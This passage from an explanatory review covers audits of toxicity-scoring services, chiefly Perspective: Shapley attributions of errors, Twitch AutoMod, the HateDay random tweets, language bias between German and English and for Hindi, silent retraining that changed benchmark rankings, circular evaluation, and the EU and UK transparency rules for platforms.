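A third experiment estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision, using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The software hides words behind a placeholder and reveals them in different orders. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is revealed. In an invented example, a service scores "stupid idea" at 0.6. The score is 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.7 with only "stupid" visible, and 0.1 with only "idea" visible. Revealing "stupid" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. The value of "idea" is −0.05. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

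A ten-word sentence has 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible words, so the method requires many queries. The researchers applied it only to errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen, and still needed over a million. Group names were among the words that contributed most to false positives, while words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to false negatives. Because the researchers left out correct decisions, the experiment can't show whether the services relied on group names more when they were wrong than when they were right.

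Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. Only 6 percent of Perspective's false positives were neutral sentences it had flagged for naming a group, compared with 15 to 27 percent for the other services. Jigsaw's work on identity terms may have helped. Perspective had more trouble with slurs in acceptable contexts, which accounted for 23 percent of its false positives.

### An audit that doesn't test spelling

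None of the four datasets tests altered spelling. Spelling variations accounted for 0 to 3 percent of the sampled misses that the researchers read, depending on the service. For Perspective, this was 2 percent of 147 misses, or about three texts. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services seem to have less difficulty with spelling variations than with implied hate.

The number of such misses depends on how many disguised words the datasets contain, so the count doesn't support that conclusion. If 1 percent of ToxiGen's hateful texts had altered spellings and a service with Perspective's miss rate on that dataset missed all of them, they would still make up under 2 percent of its misses. HateCheck and NoisyHate are much better evidence on this point because they deliberately include many misspelled insults.

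### Twitch's live filter

A platform may combine a scoring model with blocklists and other rules, so an audit of the model alone can give the wrong idea of what users see. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the filter that the streaming site Twitch offers its streamers. They set up channels that nobody else could see and programmed accounts to post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets.

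At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22 percent of the hateful messages. It flagged only 6.8 percent on two datasets of implied hate. When the researchers added slurs to messages it had missed, AutoMod blocked all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5 percent of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people.

Because AutoMod depends so heavily on particular words, it should be easy to evade by changing them, and Shukla and colleagues describe it as brittle when a message is reworded without changing its meaning. The miss rates apply only to AutoMod. Some messages, mostly ones with specific slurs, disappeared before reaching it, apparently because another Twitch system had removed them.

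### One day of tweets

Most audit datasets contain far more hate than an ordinary website does. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random samples of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is widely used on Twitter. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average only 0.7 percent were hateful.

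They measured performance with average precision. To calculate it, sort the tweets from the highest score to the lowest. At each hateful tweet, work out what share of the tweets so far are hateful, then average those shares. If the only hateful tweets are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 75 percent. For Perspective's identity attack score, the results were:

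| Language | Earlier research datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | not tested | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |

Much of the fall from 95 to 10 percent in English happens because hate is rare among the tweets. Ranking texts at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share that are hateful, which is 69 percent for the English HateCheck and 0.4 percent for the English tweets. Perspective's 10.1 percent is therefore about 25 times better than chance, but it is still a poor result for a website, which has to deal with hate at its natural frequency. Tonneau and colleagues also found that offensive tweets that didn't attack a group contributed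 to the fall. On average, these made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

Perspective nevertheless did better than the open hate speech models in most comparisons. The researchers conclude that such models are too error-prone to remove posts automatically. With the best model for each language or country, human moderators would have to read a tenth of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day for English, to catch 70 to 90 percent of the hate in most samples. If they read only 1 percent of tweets, they would usually catch 20 to 40 percent of the hate.

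Unlike any of the spelling tests, HateDay includes disguised hate in the proportion that people posted it. Tonneau and colleagues don't report on it separately, and the numbers may be too small to be useful. The English sample has about 80 hateful tweets, so if 5 percent were disguised, there would be four. The whole dataset has roughly 1,700 hateful tweets, but they are spread over eight languages.

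### German tweets and their translations

Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a service added 0.1 to every German score. But a site that used one threshold for all languages would flag more German text. Nogara and colleagues found a problem of this kind in tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The German tweets had a median toxicity score of 0.132, while their machine translations into English had a median of 0.012.

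The researchers used 10,000 of the German tweets to simulate removing every tweet that scored above a threshold. At 0.7, Perspective would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English. The median increase across all thresholds was 430 percent.

Machine translation could have softened the German insults. To check, the researchers also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and reported similar results. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, even though encyclopedia articles contain few insults that translation could soften. Together, these checks are strong evidence that the language itself raised the scores.

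A German publisher could compensate for Perspective's bias by choosing a higher threshold. The bias is harder to correct in studies that compare countries. Nogara and colleagues mention one that found German Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones, a result the bias might explain.

### A Hindi insult in an English sentence

Perspective could also score an insult too low because of the language it was written in. In a test reported in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021), a short English sentence scored 0.10 with a strong Hindi insult and 0.97 with the English equivalent. The Hindi word was in Latin letters, as Indian users often write it, so many readers in India would have understood it immediately. Perspective seems not to have recognized it, much as with "idiiot" in 2017,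 although the Hindi word was not disguised.

To find such words, the researchers ran 73 million tweets from seven countries through Perspective and looked for words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They then put each word into 33 template sentences to see how it affected the score. Some insults specific to a country had little effect, while harmless words could change the score a lot. For example, "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

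People from each country then rated how offensive the words were. Raters in India found words that had raised Perspective's scores, such as "muslim" and "hindu", no more offensive on average than words that had barely changed the scores. This supports the researchers' view that Perspective had learned a bias and hadn't simply picked up local usage.

The 0.10 comes from a paper published in April 2021, eight months before Jigsaw added Hindi and Hinglish. It is good evidence of a gap at that time, but the score may have changed since. (Two of the four researchers worked at Google Research, so this wasn't strictly an outside audit, though they relied on scores and had no access to Perspective's training data.)

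### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and warned users that scores might change without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and compared the results with scores from before September 2020. The paper gives the drop in the number of toxic prompts as 49 percent, but its own table shows a fall from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

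Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks models. The benchmark was less than six months old, but the share of text scored as toxic had changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd although its text had not changed. HELM had scored each model when it was added, so the old ranking compared results from different versions of Perspective.

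Some of the largest changes were obvious improvements. Perspective's score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and its score for a sentence with a phonetically respelled swear word rose from 0.21 to 0.91. In these examples, Perspective stopped mistaking an unfamiliar name for an obscenity and became better at recognising altered spelling. The examples come from a list of the most extreme changes, so they don't show whether Perspective improved in both ways generally.

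Changes this large are consistent with either a move to the byte-level model or ordinary retraining of an older one. Perspective didn't report which version produced each score, so the results can't show whether or when it switched to the byte-level model for English.

### Comparing evasion studies from different years

Retraining can change the result of an evasion test even if the service handles misspellings no better or worse than before. Suppose that misspelling an insult always lowers a comment's score by 0.3, and that a site flags comments that score 0.5 or higher. Before retraining, the correctly spelled comment scores 0.9 and the misspelled one scores 0.6, so the site catches both. After retraining, the correctly spelled comment scores 0.75 and the misspelled one scores 0.45, so the site misses the misspelled one.

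Something like this may well have happened, since the average score in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19 between the two dates. A study can guard against this by scoring each altered comment and its original on the same day and reporting both scores and the date.

HateCheck, the random test by Le and colleagues, and NoisyHate were carried out between 2020 and 2023 and found falls of 14 to 26 percentage points. Each is reasonable evidence for the version of Perspective it tested. The similar results don't show that Perspective stayed the same, since a change in the service could have offset the differences between the test sentences.

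### Grading with the tool that supplied the labels

In their 2026 review of 241 papers, Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's errors spread through research because people used it at several stages of the same work. Researchers labelled training examples with its scores, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective to grade the models' output, which Hartmann and colleagues call circular evaluation.

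If Perspective gives the misspelled insult "You are stuppid" a low toxicity score, a detector trained on that label is trained to classify the sentence as harmless. If Perspective also supplies the labels for the final test, the test counts this mistake as a correct answer. A human reader labelling either the training data or the test data would have caught the error.

The argument is sound, but the review doesn't measure how much damage circular evaluation did. By its own account, its claims about this rest on qualitative evidence and a literature search. Many of the 241 papers also avoid the problem. For example, the 83 that tested Perspective as a classifier generally compared it with labels from other sources, though some of those labels came from Jigsaw's own rating scheme.

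Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, training comments and tests of its own biases, which gave critics unusually good material. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues therefore warn against treating the amount of criticism as evidence that Perspective was worse than closed competitors. Their 2025 audit supports the warning, since Google's other moderation service was less accurate than Perspective on two of the four datasets and had a lower AUC on all of them.

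### What fixed scores can still answer

Hartmann and colleagues collected the 5.9 million sets of scores in their archive between 22 May and 28 August 2026, so the archive describes Perspective in its last year. Each record has scores for six attributes and the time of the request. It doesn't include the text, which users have to get from the original dataset, or the model version, which Perspective never disclosed.

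Because HateCheck is in the archive, anyone can now calculate how well Perspective handled HateCheck's misspelled hate and reclaimed slurs in 2026 and compare the results with those from December 2020. If Perspective caught more of the misspellings but flagged more of the reclaimed slurs, that would be the first direct sign of the conflict described in the previous section. It would not prove the conflict exists, because much else about the service changed in those years. HateCheck has also been public for most of that time, so Perspective could have been trained on some of its sentences.

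The archive also includes HateDay and nearly two million Civil Comments records. Researchers could search these for words that commenters disguised themselves and see how the comments scored. The archive can't show what those comments would have scored with normal spelling, or how a spelling that becomes popular in 2027 would score, because both require new requests to Perspective. A researcher could train a model on the archived scores to imitate Perspective, but it might score new spellings differently.

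The archive's list of datasets doesn't include NoisyHate or the altered comments of Le and colleagues. Anyone who already has access to Perspective has until 31 December to score NoisyHate for the archive. The dataset has 1,339 altered sentences, so scoring them and their originals would take 2,678 requests, or about 45 minutes at Perspective's usual limit of one request a second.

### What platforms have to disclose

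Outsiders would need fewer audits if platforms published their own error rates. In the European Union, Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest companies that host users' posts to report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must describe any automated tools and give indicators of their accuracy and "possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by language, which could expose a problem like the one Nogara and colleagues found in German.

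The article doesn't specify how to calculate the error rate. A platform might count the automatic removals it reversed on appeal. If it removed 10,000 comments, received 300 appeals and restored 100 comments, it could report an error rate of 1 percent. That figure leaves out mistaken removals that nobody appealed against and all the abuse the software missed, including insults spelled to evade it.

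Platforms covered by the DSA must also explain individual moderation decisions, and many of these explanations go into a public database. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies that found limited reporting in the database and too little information about the posts concerned.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, sends certain large services a notice each year specifying what their transparency reports must cover. Whether the public learns how often a filter misses abuse therefore depends on what Ofcom asks for.

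To estimate misses, someone has to read a random sample of posts, including ones the software didn't flag. Singh and colleagues could do this for the social network Bluesky because it publishes a log of its moderation labels. They read 1,000 labelled posts and agreed with 83.7 percent of the labels. In 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as Bluesky had labelled, so it had labelled about 22 percent of them. That estimate is rough because a sample this small contains few harmful posts, and the researchers did the judging themselves. It also covers all kinds of harm, and most of Bluesky's labels are for sexual images, so it isn't a miss rate for insults.

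These reporting duties apply to platforms and don't always cover a company that only supplies toxicity scores. The DSA also gives approved researchers the right to request data from very large platforms, including Google's. According to Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit, that right doesn't extend to Jigsaw.
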